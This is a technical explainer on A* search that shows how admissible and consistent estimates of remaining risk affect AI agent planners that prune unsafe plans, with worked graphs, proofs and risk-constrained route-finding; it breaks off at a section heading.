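# Admissible and consistent estimates of remaining risk in planners that prune unsafe plans

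## How A* uses an estimate, and what changes when the estimate is of risk

A* (pronounced "A-star") is an algorithm that finds a lowest-cost path from a starting point to a goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968) at the Stanford Research Institute, where a team was building Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions. It has since been used for road routes, puzzles, video games and sentence parsing. A* saves work by estimating the remaining cost of each partial path and extending the path with the lowest estimated total cost first. Its guarantees depend on whether the estimate is admissible and whether it is consistent.

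A planner for an AI agent can add up risk instead of distance. It assigns each candidate action a probability of causing harm, estimates the risk still ahead, and discards, or prunes, the branches whose total is too high. The estimate of remaining risk often comes from a trained model, whose errors are much harder to bound than those of a straight-line distance on a map.

### How the search proceeds

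A search problem consists of states, which are the situations the planner can be in, and steps between them, each with a cost. On a road map, the states are towns and the steps are roads. A node is one way of reaching a state, so two routes into the same town give two nodes, and the second is a duplicate. Expanding a node means generating all its successors, which on the road map are the nodes reached by extending its route by one road.

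A* keeps an open list of nodes that await expansion and a closed list of nodes it has already expanded. For every node n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the path that led to n and h(n) is the estimated cost from n to the goal. It takes the open node with the smallest f, expands it, moves it to the closed list, and repeats. When a duplicate turns up, A* keeps only the node with the smaller g. If the dearer node is already on the closed list, A* throws it out and puts the cheaper one on the open list, so that it will expand the same state a second time. The search ends when a goal node has the smallest f on the open list, which can be well after a goal node first appears there.

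For roads, Hart and his co-authors suggested the straight-line distance to the goal as h. If h = 0 everywhere, the algorithm orders nodes only by cost so far and becomes Dijkstra's older shortest-path algorithm.

### What the two properties guarantee

The true lowest cost from a node n to the goal is h*(n). An estimate h is admissible if it never overstates this cost, so that h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every node. It is consistent if h = 0 at the goal and no step lowers the estimate by more than the step's cost, so that h(n) ≤ c(n,n') + h(n') for every step from n to n'. Straight-line distance has both properties when the cost is road distance, because no road is shorter than the straight line between its ends and straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality.

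When h is admissible, A* returns a path with the lowest possible cost, C. As long as the search is running, some open node on a lowest-cost path has the correct g. This is the first node on the path that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest cost. For this node, f = g + h ≤ g + h* = C. A goal node reached at a cost above C has an f above C, because h is zero at a goal. A* therefore expands the node on the lowest-cost path first and cannot return a path that costs more than C.

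The proof also requires the search to end, so Hart and colleagues assumed that every step has a cost of at least some fixed δ > 0. Risk violates this assumption because a harmless step adds no risk. The search still ends if there are finitely many states, but if an agent can always take another harmless step, such as reading another file, A* could run forever without f increasing.

Consistency implies admissibility. On a lowest-cost path from n to the goal, each step from m to m' satisfies h(m) − h(m') ≤ c(m,m'). When these inequalities are added, the intermediate estimates on the left cancel, leaving h(n) − h(goal), which equals h(n) because h(goal) = 0. The right side sums to the path's cost, h*(n), so h(n) ≤ h*(n).

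Consistency also limits A* to one expansion per state. Suppose A* is about to expand a state s through a node whose g is higher than the lowest cost of reaching s. By the argument above, some open node m on a cheapest path to s has the lowest possible g. Summing the consistency condition along the rest of that path gives h(m) ≤ c(m,s) + h(s), where c(m,s) is the cost from m to s. Adding g(m) to both sides shows that f(m) is at most the lowest cost of reaching s plus h(s). This is less than the f of the node A* was about to expand, so A* would have expanded m first. The first expansion of a state therefore uses a cheapest path to it, and A* can ignore any later duplicate.

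An admissible estimate need not be consistent. It can stay below the true cost everywhere and still fall by more than the cost of the step between two neighbours. Hart and his co-authors give the example of an estimate of 8 at the start and 1 at a town six units away. The estimate of 8 was based on knowing that the goal is at least eight units from the start, but the estimate of 1 was not. They expected consistency to hold when a rule applies the same measurements of the problem at every node, and to fail when the rule depends on something that varies independently of the state, such as a random variable. A risk score sampled from a language model fits the second description rather well, since two calls on the same state can return different scores.

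### A graph with four states

*Inconsistent Heuristics in Theory and Practice*, by Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, gives a small example of an estimate that is admissible but inconsistent. From the start a, one step leads to b at cost 1 and another leads to c at cost 3. A step from b to c costs 1, and a step from c to the goal costs 5. All steps are treated here as one-way. The cheapest path goes through b and then c and costs 7, while going straight from a to c costs 8 in total. The estimate is admissible because its values, h(a) = 4, h(b) = 6 and h(c) = 1, never exceed the true remaining costs of 7, 6 and 5. It is inconsistent because it drops by 5 on the step from b to c, which costs only 1. Raising h(c) to 5 makes it consistent.

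| Order of selection | With h(c) = 1 | With h(c) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, f = 0 + 4 = 4 | a, f = 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 2 | c, f = 3 + 1 = 4 | b, f = 1 + 6 = 7 |
| 3 | b, f = 1 + 6 = 7 | c, f = 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 4 | c again, f = 2 + 1 = 3 | goal, f = 7 |
| 5 | goal, f = 7 | |

In the left-hand run, the low estimate at c leads A* to expand c via the higher-cost route, which puts a goal node of cost 8 on the open list. Since b has an f of 7, A* expands b before accepting that goal, finds the lower-cost route to c, and has to expand c again. Both runs return the path of cost 7. The inconsistency causes one extra expansion here, but it can cause many more on larger graphs.

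Either of two changes to the left-hand run makes A* return the suboptimal path of cost 8. If the programmer saves effort by never reopening a closed state, A* ignores the lower-cost route into c. If h(b) is 8 instead of 6, the estimate exceeds the true cost and b gets an f of 9, so A* accepts the path of cost 8 before expanding b.

### From failure probability to additive cost

A* adds up costs, and failure probabilities do not add: two steps that each fail half the time leave a quarter of runs intact. Survival probabilities multiply, though, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. If step i fails with probability p_i, a plan survives with probability (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k), and

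−ln(survival) = Σ −ln(1 − p_i).

Each step gets the cost −ln(1 − p), where p is its probability of failure. The cost is zero for a harmless step, 0.01005 for a failure probability of 1%, 0.105 for 10%, 0.693 for 50%, and infinite for certain failure. The path with the smallest total cost is the most likely to survive. *Robust Routing in Interdependent Networks* (2017) uses this cost as the length of a network node, so that a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the most reliable route. The logarithm is convenient but not essential, since A* also works with some other ways of combining costs. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) covers planning around trains that depart and shops that close. There, g is a function of time, and steps combine by function composition.

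Suppose one unit of cost in the four-state graph stands for 0.01 on the logarithmic scale. The path through b then fails with probability 6.8% and the direct path with probability 7.7%. A risk limit of 7% converts in the same way, to 7.26 units. With the admissible estimate h(b) = 6, the node b has an f of 7 and stays in the search. With h(b) = 8, its f is 9, and a planner that prunes everything above the limit drops it. The direct path also exceeds the limit, so the planner reports that no acceptable plan exists, even though the path through b is within the limit. If the estimate affected only the order of search, overstating it would often just make the search slower.

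Both properties of the estimate have an equivalent in plain probabilities. Let r(s) be the estimated failure probability from state s onward, with h = −ln(1 − r). Then h is admissible exactly when r never exceeds the lowest remaining risk, and consistency becomes

r(s) ≤ p + (1 − p) · r(s')

for a step from s to s' that fails with probability p. A model that puts the remaining risk at 30% before a step with p = 2%, and at 10% after it, breaks this condition, because the right-hand side is only 11.8%.

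The conversion assumes that each p_i is the probability that step i fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The product is then exact for any plan. Using A* also requires the stronger assumption that this probability depends on the step alone, because A* attaches a single p to each step, whatever path led there.

A hidden common cause can make A* discard the safer plan. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in component 1 or component 2, and two routes lead to a midpoint. Route A works exactly when the fault is in component 1, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Route B works 90% of the time when the fault is in component 2 and never otherwise, so it succeeds 45% of the time. The last step, from the midpoint to the goal, works only if the fault is in component 2. A* compares the routes at the midpoint and discards B as the riskier duplicate. But A followed by the last step always fails,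 while B followed by the last step succeeds 45% of the time.

*Reachability Under Uncertainty* (Chang and Amir, 2012) studies this situation in general. When edges fail independently, their logarithmic costs add, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the most reliable path. When a hidden variable influences several edges, the most reliable path may reach an earlier point by a route that is not the most reliable one to that point, and Chang and Amir prove that finding the most reliable path is NP-hard. Their exact method for a special case records a path's survival probability separately for every value of the hidden variable, which takes time exponential in the number of values. An AI agent's steps can also share a cause of failure, such as a misreading of the user's request that makes every later step dangerous.

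A related error occurs in robot motion planning, where planners check a path for collisions at several points and combine the probabilities. Adding the collision probabilities treats the collisions as mutually exclusive, and multiplying the survival probabilities treats them as independent. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that, for the class of robot models it analyses, placing ever more checkpoints on a fixed path drives the sum to infinity and the failure probability computed from the product to 1, whatever the path's true risk. Neighbouring checkpoints largely detect the same collision, so the formulas count it repeatedly. A planner that scored each of an agent's keystrokes separately could overestimate risk in the same way.

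*Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) explains that conditioning the collision probability at each checkpoint on no earlier collision relaxes the independence assumption. But none of these formulas is guaranteed to always overestimate or always underestimate risk, because a robot can also collide between checkpoints. This matters for pruning, which depends on knowing whether an estimate is too high or too low.

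### The safest continuation and the agent's own

"Remaining risk" can refer to either of two probabilities of failure from a given state onward. The lowest remaining risk is the probability of failure if the agent follows the safest continuation. The risk under the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is the probability of failure if it keeps following that policy. The risk under the policy is never below the lowest remaining risk.

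*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the lowest remaining risk is far below the risk of acting carelessly. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A shield uses such a model to block or replace an agent's actions.) The agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can act carefully, at no risk, or carelessly, with a 10% chance of failure. In the third, it faces a 10% chance of failure whatever it does. The lowest remaining risk from the start is therefore 10%, but an agent that is careless both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

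In A*, h* corresponds to the lowest remaining risk, since it assumes that the best continuation follows. A model trained on records of an agent's runs will tend to learn the risk under that agent's own choices instead. Even if such a model predicts the agent's failures perfectly, it overstates the lowest remaining risk wherever the agent is less careful than it could be, so it is inadmissible. With a risk limit of 20%, pruning the start because this agent fails 27.1% of the time would discard a plan with a risk of 10%. That is a mistake if the planner will choose the remaining actions, but pruning is right if the careless agent will choose them.

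### What each bound permits

Take a risk limit for the whole plan, and count the risk the plan has already run together with the risk still ahead. Then:

- If a lower bound on the lowest total risk exceeds the limit, pruning is justified. No continuation can bring the plan back within the limit.
- If an upper bound on the total risk under the policy that the agent will follow is within the limit, approval is justified.
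- If the limit lies between the two bounds, neither decision follows.

*Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) applies the same logic to the probability of success, which reverses the directions of the bounds. The search checks whether any policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability. It stops and returns yes once a lower bound on the best success probability reaches the threshold, or no once an upper bound drops below it. An upper bound on success gives a lower bound on failure, so the no result is the one that justifies pruning. If neither bound settles the question, *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) offers the options of reporting "unknown" or computing until the bounds are tight enough to decide.

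In Heck and colleagues' three-state model, an optimistic shield and a pessimistic shield can disagree about the same action. An agent that tosses a fair coin in the first state to choose between being careful and careless has a total risk of 14.5% if it is careful afterwards and 23.05% if it is careless in the second state. With a limit of 20%, an optimistic shield allows the coin toss because it assumes the agent will be careful afterwards, while a pessimistic shield blocks it because it assumes the agent will be careless. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, their optimistic shield allows every safe policy but also some unsafe ones, while their pessimistic shield blocks every unsafe policy but also interferes with some safe ones. They also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state problem on which no shield can allow every safe policy and block every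 unsafe one.

An admissible estimate of remaining risk can be too low but never too high, so it keeps a planner from discarding good plans but does not stop bad ones from passing. For example, an estimate of zero everywhere is admissible and even consistent, but a planner using it prunes nothing until the risk already run exceeds the limit by itself. A perfect estimate of the lowest remaining risk prunes better but still passes the careless agent above, since 10% is within the limit of 20%. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) notes that collision estimates that are too high can make every plan look infeasible, and that estimates that are too low can yield unsafe plans.

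Value iteration, the standard method for computing the lowest remaining risk, also errs on the low side. It starts with a risk of 1 at unsafe states and 0 at all others, then repeatedly replaces each state's number with the smallest expected value among the actions available there. After k rounds, a state's number is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, which approaches the true value from below. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out that stopping early gives only a lower bound and that their safety guarantee needs an upper one, so they compute an upper bound instead. That bound alone would show only that a safe continuation exists, so their shield also gives the agent a risk allowance and restricts its actions so that the allowance is always enough for a safe continuation.

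*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that checks each action before the agent takes it, with a known cautious policy chosen in advance as the fallback. The check adds the cost so far, the cost of the proposed action, and the cautious policy's worst expected future cost across all plausible models of the environment. If the total is below the limit, the agent may act; otherwise the cautious policy takes over. The sum excludes the agent's own later choices because the cautious policy can replace them whenever the next check fails.

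A check of this kind is much weaker if it leaves out the risk already taken. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if the safest continuation after it keeps the risk over a fixed number of steps below a threshold. To keep the computation tractable, it ignores risk that the agent took earlier. Suppose the threshold is 6%, and at every step the agent can choose an action that fails 5% of the time but after which it could continue without risk. The shield allows each of these actions, but an agent that takes ten in a row fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

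## Admissible but inconsistent estimates: repeated expansion in A*

In the four-state graph, an inconsistent estimate caused A* to make one extra expansion, but in the worst case it causes far more. In 1977 Martelli described a family of graphs on which the number of expansions doubles with every added state, even though the estimate is admissible. Later work showed that this growth requires very unusual edge costs. Many planners for AI agents also avoid the problem altogether, because they don't detect when two nodes represent the same state.

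### Sixteen expansions on six states

Felner and colleagues reproduce G5, one of Martelli's family of graphs. Its states are numbered from n5, the start, down to n0, the goal, and every step leads to a lower-numbered state.

| From | Estimate h | Cost to n4 | to n3 | to n2 | to n1 | to n0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n5 | 23 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 11 | |
| n4 | 13 | | 1 | 4 | 6 | |
| n3 | 7 | | | 1 | 3 | |
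| n2 | 3 | | | | 1 | |
| n1 | 0 | | | | | 19 |

The cheapest path visits every state in turn and costs 23. The true remaining costs at n5, n4, n3, n2 and n1 are 23, 22, 21, 20 and 19. The estimate never exceeds these, so it is admissible. It is also inconsistent, because it falls by 10 between n5 and n4, a step that costs 1.

After expanding n5, A* has n1, n2, n3 and n4 on the open list with f-values of 11, 12, 13 and 14. It first expands n1 at a path cost of 11. It then expands n2, finds a path to n1 with a cost of 10, and expands n1 again. Expanding n3 gives lower-cost paths to both n1 and n2, so A* expands n1 at a cost of 9, n2 at 7, and n1 again at 8.

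n4 has the smallest f only after these expansions. The paths through n4 reach n3, n2 and n1 for 4 units less than the direct steps from n5, so A* repeats all seven expansions of those three states in the same order. By the time it selects the goal, it has expanded n5 and n4 once each, n3 twice, n2 four times and n1 eight times, for a total of 16 expansions. With an estimate of zero everywhere, A* would have needed five.

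Each larger member of the family adds a state that A* reaches even later and that makes it repeat all its earlier expansions. Each added state must save more than the one before. When A* reaches n4, it has already lowered the cost of n1 from 11 to 8, so n4 must save more than 3 units to restart the whole sequence. The next state must save 8 units, and the one after that 16.

### Why the blow-up needs enormous costs

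Felner and colleagues derive a bound from this observation. They assume that step costs are non-negative integers and write Δ for the greatest common divisor of the non-zero costs. Let N be the number of distinct states that A* expands, including the goal, and M the total number of expansions.

If M is larger than N, some state K has at least (M − N)/N repeat expansions. Each repeat means that A* has found a path to K that is cheaper by at least Δ. A* therefore first expanded K at a cost at least Δ(M − N)/N above the cost of the last path it found. It would have found that last path earlier if some node B on it had not had a high f. Since B is no more expensive to reach than K is by that path, the high f must come from B's estimate, which is at least Δ(M − N)/N. But A* expands B before the goal, so f(B) cannot exceed the lowest solution cost C. This gives

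M ≤ N + N·C/Δ.

If no step costs more than m, the cheapest path has at most N − 1 steps and costs at most m(N − 1), so

M ≤ N + N·m·(N − 1)/Δ.

For a fixed m, the work therefore grows at most with the square of the number of states. It can grow exponentially only if the costs do too, as in Martelli's graphs. Felner and colleagues add that nobody had reported exponential behaviour in a real application of A*.

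Costs of the form −ln(1 − p) are not integers, but a planner can satisfy the proof by rounding them to multiples of a small unit such as 0.001. The proof also allows steps of zero cost, such as harmless actions. If the safest plan fails with a probability of at most 10%, its cost is at most about 105 units, and the first bound gives at most 106 expansions per state on average. That worst case is tolerable for planning on a map, but probably not for an agent that must call a language model for every expansion.

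Other algorithms do better in the worst case. The one in *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) runs a series of searches, each with a ceiling on f and a budget of expansions. Each search expands states in order of g, so it never expands a state twice. The algorithm raises the ceiling if the budget was enough and lowers it if the budget ran out. Once it has proved that the budget is too small to reach the goal, it doubles the budget.

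With integer costs, the new algorithm makes at most on the order of n log C expansions, where n is the number of states reachable without f exceeding C. On a graph of 20,002 states designed to provoke repeated expansions, A* made 75 million expansions and the new algorithm's best variant made about 36,000.

### Pathmax

An obvious remedy is to repair the estimate during the search. If a parent's estimate is 10 and the step to its child costs 1, the child must be at least 9 from the goal, whatever its own estimate is. Pathmax, which Mérő introduced in 1984, uses this to raise the child's estimate:

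h(child) ← max(h(child), h(parent) − c(parent, child)).

The new estimate is still admissible, and f no longer falls along the path that A* has just followed. But A* can expand a state more than once, as an example from Felner and colleagues shows. The start leads to a at cost 1 and to c at cost 10. State a leads to b at cost 1, c leads to b at cost 10, and b leads to the goal at cost 98. The estimates are 98 at a, 20 at c and 1 at b.

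A* expands c first, because its f is 30 and that of a is 99. It then reaches b through c at a cost of 20. Pathmax raises the f of b from 21 to 30, which is still far below 99, so A* expands b before a. If a large region of states with low estimates lies beyond b, A* expands all of it before a as well. When A* finally expands a, it finds a path to b with a cost of only 2, and has to expand b and the whole region again.

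The estimate at a implies that b is at least 97 from the goal, which would have been enough to keep A* from expanding b too soon. But pathmax applies this bound to b only when A* expands a, and by then A* has already expanded b.

Felner and colleagues also describe a bidirectional version, which passes high estimates from children back to their parents. It works when every step can be reversed at the same cost, as in a sliding-tile puzzle, but an agent that sends emails or deletes files cannot rely on this. They find that inconsistent estimates can even speed up a search that uses this version, because one high estimate corrects the low ones around it.

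Ordinary pathmax does not prune any additional plans when f is tested against a fixed risk limit, because it raises a child's f at most to its parent's f, and the parent has already passed the same test.

Inconsistency is easy to create by accident. Felner and colleagues point out that choosing at random among several consistent estimates can produce it. The same could happen to a planner that uses one risk model for web pages and another for file operations. Taking the highest of several consistent estimates at every state would preserve consistency, but would require running every model each time.

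### Forbidding repeats

A planner can also skip reopening closed states. On G5, A* then makes five expansions and returns a path of cost 30 instead of 23.

Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014), in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, measured the effect on 35,360 route-finding problems from ten 512-by-512 grid maps with obstacles on 40% of the squares. Their distance estimate was consistent, but they multiplied it by a weight, a common way to make A* reach the goal faster. A weight above 1 can make the estimate both inadmissible and inconsistent. A developer who multiplies a model's risk scores by a safety factor does much the same thing.

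| Weight | Expansions relative to A*, repeats forbidden | Expansions relative to A*, repeats allowed | Share of repeats when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.52 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.17 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.28 | 91% |

At weight 10, the search visited only 30% as many distinct states as ordinary A*, but it expanded each about eleven times on average. Forbidding repeated expansions made it faster than ordinary A* at every weight above 1, with a modest loss in path quality. At weight 10, paths were on average 18% worse than the best ones, compared with 12% when repeats were allowed.

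Learned estimates do not always cause this much repeated expansion. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, trained neural networks to estimate the remaining moves in three small puzzles, with nothing to ensure consistency. The average number of reopened states was zero for every network, including one that overstated the remaining cost on 34% of the test positions of the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle with eight tiles. The result may not carry over to harder problems, because every move cost 1 and the 8-puzzle searches averaged fewer than 20 expansions, which left few chances to reopen a state.

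Valenzano and colleagues also prove a limit on how much forbidding repeated expansions can raise the cost of the path found. They define the inconsistency of a step as the amount by which the drop in the estimate exceeds the step's cost, or zero if it does not. The path found costs at most C + T, where C is the cost of a cheapest path and T is the sum of the inconsistencies of its steps, excluding the first.

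The proof considers an open node on the optimal path when A* selects a goal. A* may have passed over this node because it reached the node by a suboptimal route, or because the node's estimate is too high. The inconsistency on the path up to the node bounds the error in the route, and the inconsistency after the node bounds the error in the estimate. The inconsistency on the first step does not count because A* expands the start first and so immediately finds the optimal route to the next state on the path.

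On G5 the remaining steps have inconsistencies of 5, 3, 2 and 0, so the theorem allows a cost of up to 33. The actual cost is 30. The theorem also holds for inadmissible estimates. _Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*_ (2025) extends the analysis to searches that do reopen states, where the first of the two errors does not occur.

No better bound is possible in general, because Valenzano and colleagues can take any path and build a graph around it where the loss comes arbitrarily close to T. But the bound can be very loose in practice. On the maps at weight 10, it guaranteed only that path costs would be at most 475% above the optimal cost.

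### The loss in survival probability

Valenzano and colleagues do not discuss risk, but a version for risk can be derived from their theorem. With step costs of −ln(1 − p), a plan of cost C survives with probability e^(−C). If the plan found costs at most C + T, then

survival of the plan found ≥ survival of the best plan × e^(−T).

A single step from s to s' contributes a factor of (1 − r(s)) / ((1 − p)(1 − r(s'))), or 1 if that is smaller, where p is the risk of the step itself and r is the estimated remaining risk. In the model from the previous section, the estimated remaining risk is 30% before a step with p = 2% and 10% after it, so the factor is 0.7/0.882, or about 0.79. If the best plan survives with probability 95% and this is the only inconsistent step that counts, the plan found survives with probability at least 75%.

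Small inconsistencies also add up over a long plan. An inconsistency of 0.01 on each of 50 steps gives a factor of 0.61, which lowers the guarantee from 95% to 58%.

The derivation needs several conditions:

- Each step's failure probability depends on the step alone, as A* requires anyway.
- The estimated risk is zero at the goal and below 100% wherever some continuation could still succeed.
- A state always gets the same estimate. If the scores come from sampling a language model, the planner has to store the first answer and reuse it.
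- Any risk limit used for pruning, converted to a cost, is at least C + T. In that case every node that A* would have expanded is within the limit, so pruning does not change the result.

An admissible estimate justifies pruning only if the planner also has the lowest g for the state, or a lower bound on it. In the four-state graph with the admissible estimate h(c) = 1, a risk limit of 7% should allow the path through b, which fails with probability 6.8%. But A* expands c by the direct route first and prunes the resulting plan because it is over the limit. If A* is not allowed to reopen c, it then ignores the lower-risk route through b and reports that no acceptable plan exists.

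### Whether an agent's planner has duplicates

All of this assumes that the planner detects when two paths lead to the same state. A language-model agent often works from a transcript of everything it has done and every reply it has received. If the planner treats the whole transcript as the state, different histories always lead to different states. Each state can then be reached by only one path, so A* expands it at most once, even if the estimate is inconsistent. In that case, an admissible estimate is enough for both guarantees.

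As Helmert and colleagues note, a search over paths expands a state again for every path that reaches it. On G5, such a search has 16 nodes to expand before the goal, one for each path to a non-goal state. A* with Martelli's estimate also made 16 expansions, so the inconsistency eliminated the entire benefit of detecting duplicates.

Merging histories that complete the same tasks can make the search much smaller. Suppose an agent has to complete ten independent tasks in any order. There are 1,024 possible sets of completed tasks, but almost 9.9 million histories, counting unfinished ones. If the risk of each task does not depend on when the agent does it, merging also avoids the problems above, because every order of the same tasks has the same total cost. Dinh and Dinh (2013), in _Inconsistency and Accuracy of Heuristics with A* Search_, use this property in a search that removes items from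 an overfull knapsack. All paths to a given set of items cost the same, so A* never reopens a state and does not need a consistent estimate.

Some recent planners merge states. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for environments where actions can fail at random. When an action leads to a state that is already in the search tree, the planner goes to the existing node instead of adding a new one. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly runs trial plans from the start and favours branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Repeated visits are part of this method, so A*'s guarantee of a single expansion has no direct counterpart. But merging allows several paths to lead to the same node, so a planner that combined it with A* would need either a consistent estimate or a rule for reopening states.

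*GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) also merges equal states. It represents a state as a set of facts, such as which resources the agent holds, and stores each set once, along with the predicted results of the actions available there. The planner scores a state by its predicted distance to the goal and ignores the cost of the path that led to it, so finding a lower-cost path to a known state doesn't change its score or cause it to be expanded again. The score also ignores the risk already taken along the path. If a developer added that risk to the score, the planner would need a rule for handling a safer path to a known state.

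Descriptions written by a language model are harder to compare than exact sets of facts, because the same state can be worded in different ways. Deng and colleagues give the example of "the person is right to the table" and "the table is left to the person". Their planner converts descriptions to numerical vectors and treats states as the same if the vectors are similar. This could be dangerous for a planner that prunes on risk, because two descriptions may be nearly identical except that a backup exists in only one. If A* merged them, it would keep the one with the lower g-value, which might well be the one where the agent had skipped the backup.

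## Route-finding with a limit on risk: why one visit per state is not enough

Most tasks have a cost, such as time, money or calls to a language model, as well as a risk. The user wants the lowest-cost plan whose total risk does not exceed a limit. On a graph where every step has a cost and a risk, this is the constrained shortest path problem. This section covers only plans that are fixed sequences of steps, because plans that branch on chance need a different kind of search.

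A limit on risk breaks A*'s guarantee that it expands each state only once. The planner may have to expand the same state many times, even if its estimates of remaining cost and remaining risk are exact and consistent.

### Two ways to reach the same state

Suppose the risk limit is 10% and every plan passes through a state m. The planner can reach m at a cost of 2 with a risk of 5%, or at a cost of 5 with a risk of 1%. From m, a fast route to the goal costs 1 and has a risk of 8%, while a slow route costs 6 and has no risk. Since survival probabilities multiply, the four possible plans are:

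| Arrival at m | Route from m | Total cost | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (2, 5%) | Fast | 3 | 12.6% | No |
| Cheap (2, 5%) | Slow | 8 | 5% | Yes |
| Safe (5, 1%) | Fast | 6 | 8.9% | Yes |
| Safe (5, 1%) | Slow | 11 | 1% | Yes |

The best plan costs 6 and reaches m by the safe, higher-cost path, but ordinary A* misses it. With exact estimates of remaining cost, f is 3 for the lower-cost path to m and 6 for the safe path, so A* expands m through the lower-cost path first. By the single-expansion proof, this is the lowest-cost path to m, so A* ignores the safe path as a duplicate. One of the two remaining plans exceeds the risk limit, so A* returns the other, which costs 8.

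The proof is still correct, but it covers only cost. A* can normally discard the higher-cost of two paths to a state because any continuation of it can also follow the lower-cost path. Here, the risk limit allows the fast route only after the safe arrival. Keeping only the safest arrival doesn't always work either. With a limit of 13%, the best plan would be the low-cost arrival followed by the fast route, at a cost of 3.

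A planner can avoid the problem by treating "m with 5% risk" and "m with 1% risk" as different states. Similarly, each search state in the route planner from *CRAFT* (2026) includes the cost so far and the level of every limited resource, such as battery charge. A* then needs to expand each of these detailed states only once, but there can be far more of them than places on the map.

### Dominance

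An arrival at a state has a cost and a risk. One arrival dominates another if neither its cost nor its risk is higher and at least one is lower. For example, reaching m at a cost of 2 with a risk of 5% dominates reaching it at a cost of 3 with a risk of 6%. The planner can discard the second arrival, because any continuation adds the same cost to both and multiplies both survival probabilities by the same factor.

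Neither of the two arrivals in the example dominates the other, so the planner has to keep both. In general, any undominated arrival could be part of the best plan. Suppose only one road leads from the state to the goal, and the limit equals the total risk of some undominated arrival followed by that road. Taking the road after any riskier arrival would exceed the limit, and every other arrival with the same risk or less costs more.

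The number of undominated pairs of cost and risk can double with every step. *Two-Phase Bicriterion Search for Finding Fast and Efficient Electric Vehicle Routes* (2014) describes a chain of places with two roads from each place to the next. On stage i, one road adds 1 + a_i to the first total and 1 to the second, and the other road does the reverse. If the first total is cost, the second is risk, and the a_i are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of roads has a different cost, and any saving in cost adds an equal amount of risk. No combination dominates another, so there are 1,024 undominated pairs after ten stages and over a million after twenty. The risks can all be modest. If one unit of risk stands for 0.0001 on the logarithmic scale, the ten-stage plans have risks between 0.1% and 9.8%.

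The same chain, with arbitrary a_i, shows that the problem is NP-complete. A path that keeps both totals within suitable limits exists exactly when the a_i can be split into two groups with equal sums, and no known algorithm decides that in polynomial time for all inputs.

Typical graphs can be much easier than the worst case. *Partial order approach to compute shortest paths in multimodal networks* (2011) credits Hansen (1980) with the exponential worst case, and Loui (1983) with observing that the average number of undominated paths grows only polynomially on some graphs. Still, *Multi-Objective Search* (Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large road network can have thousands of undominated routes between two points.

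Rounding risks to multiples of 0.001 on the logarithmic scale, as in the previous section, limits the number of undominated pairs a state can have. With a risk limit of 10%, the maximum is 106, one for each possible risk total. *ARGUS* (2025), which concerns routes for military ground vehicles, lists such "buckets" among the standard ways to speed up constrained searches. Rounding up ensures that approved plans are within the limit, but over 50 steps it can overstate the total risk by up to 0.05, almost half of the 0.105 that the limit allows. Rounding down never causes the planner to discard an acceptable plan, but it can let through one that exceeds the limit.

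### What consistency still provides

With a consistent cost estimate, f (the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost) never falls from a node to its successor, so the planner selects nodes in order of non-decreasing f. All arrivals at the same state share the same estimate of remaining cost, so the planner selects them in order of their cost so far. Each new arrival therefore has a cost at least as high as the earlier ones, and is worth expanding only if its risk is lower than all of theirs. The planner can check this by storing one number per state, the lowest risk at which it has expanded that state.

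Hernández, Yeoh and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and efficient bi-objective search algorithms via fast dominance checks*, use this in BOA* (Bi-Objective A*), which finds an undominated plan for every achievable trade-off between two kinds of cost. Earlier algorithms compared new paths with lists of old ones, but BOA* does every check in constant time. *A Simple and Fast Bi-Objective Search Algorithm* (2020), the original paper on BOA*, reports that the algorithm ran ten or more times faster than its predecessors. BOA* can still expand a state more than once. In an example with six states and exact estimates, it expands one state three times, and each expansion leads to a different undominated plan.

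If the cost estimate is inconsistent, the one-number check can discard the best plan. In the four-state graph with h(c) = 1, A* expanded c at a cost of 3 before it found the path of cost 2 through b. If the path through b were riskier, the check would discard it, even though neither arrival dominates the other.

The estimate of remaining risk has to be admissible but not consistent, because the planner doesn't use it to order the search. The planner uses it to discard an arrival when the risk so far plus the estimated remaining risk exceeds the limit. The search therefore still finds the best plan with learned risk scores, which are unlikely to be consistent, as long as they never overstate the lowest remaining risk and the cost estimate is consistent. Pruning is also safer than in the previous section, where A* pruned the plan through one arrival at c and then did not reopen c. Here the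 planner prunes only the arrival it has tested and can still expand the state through another arrival with less risk.

### A constrained A* search, step by step

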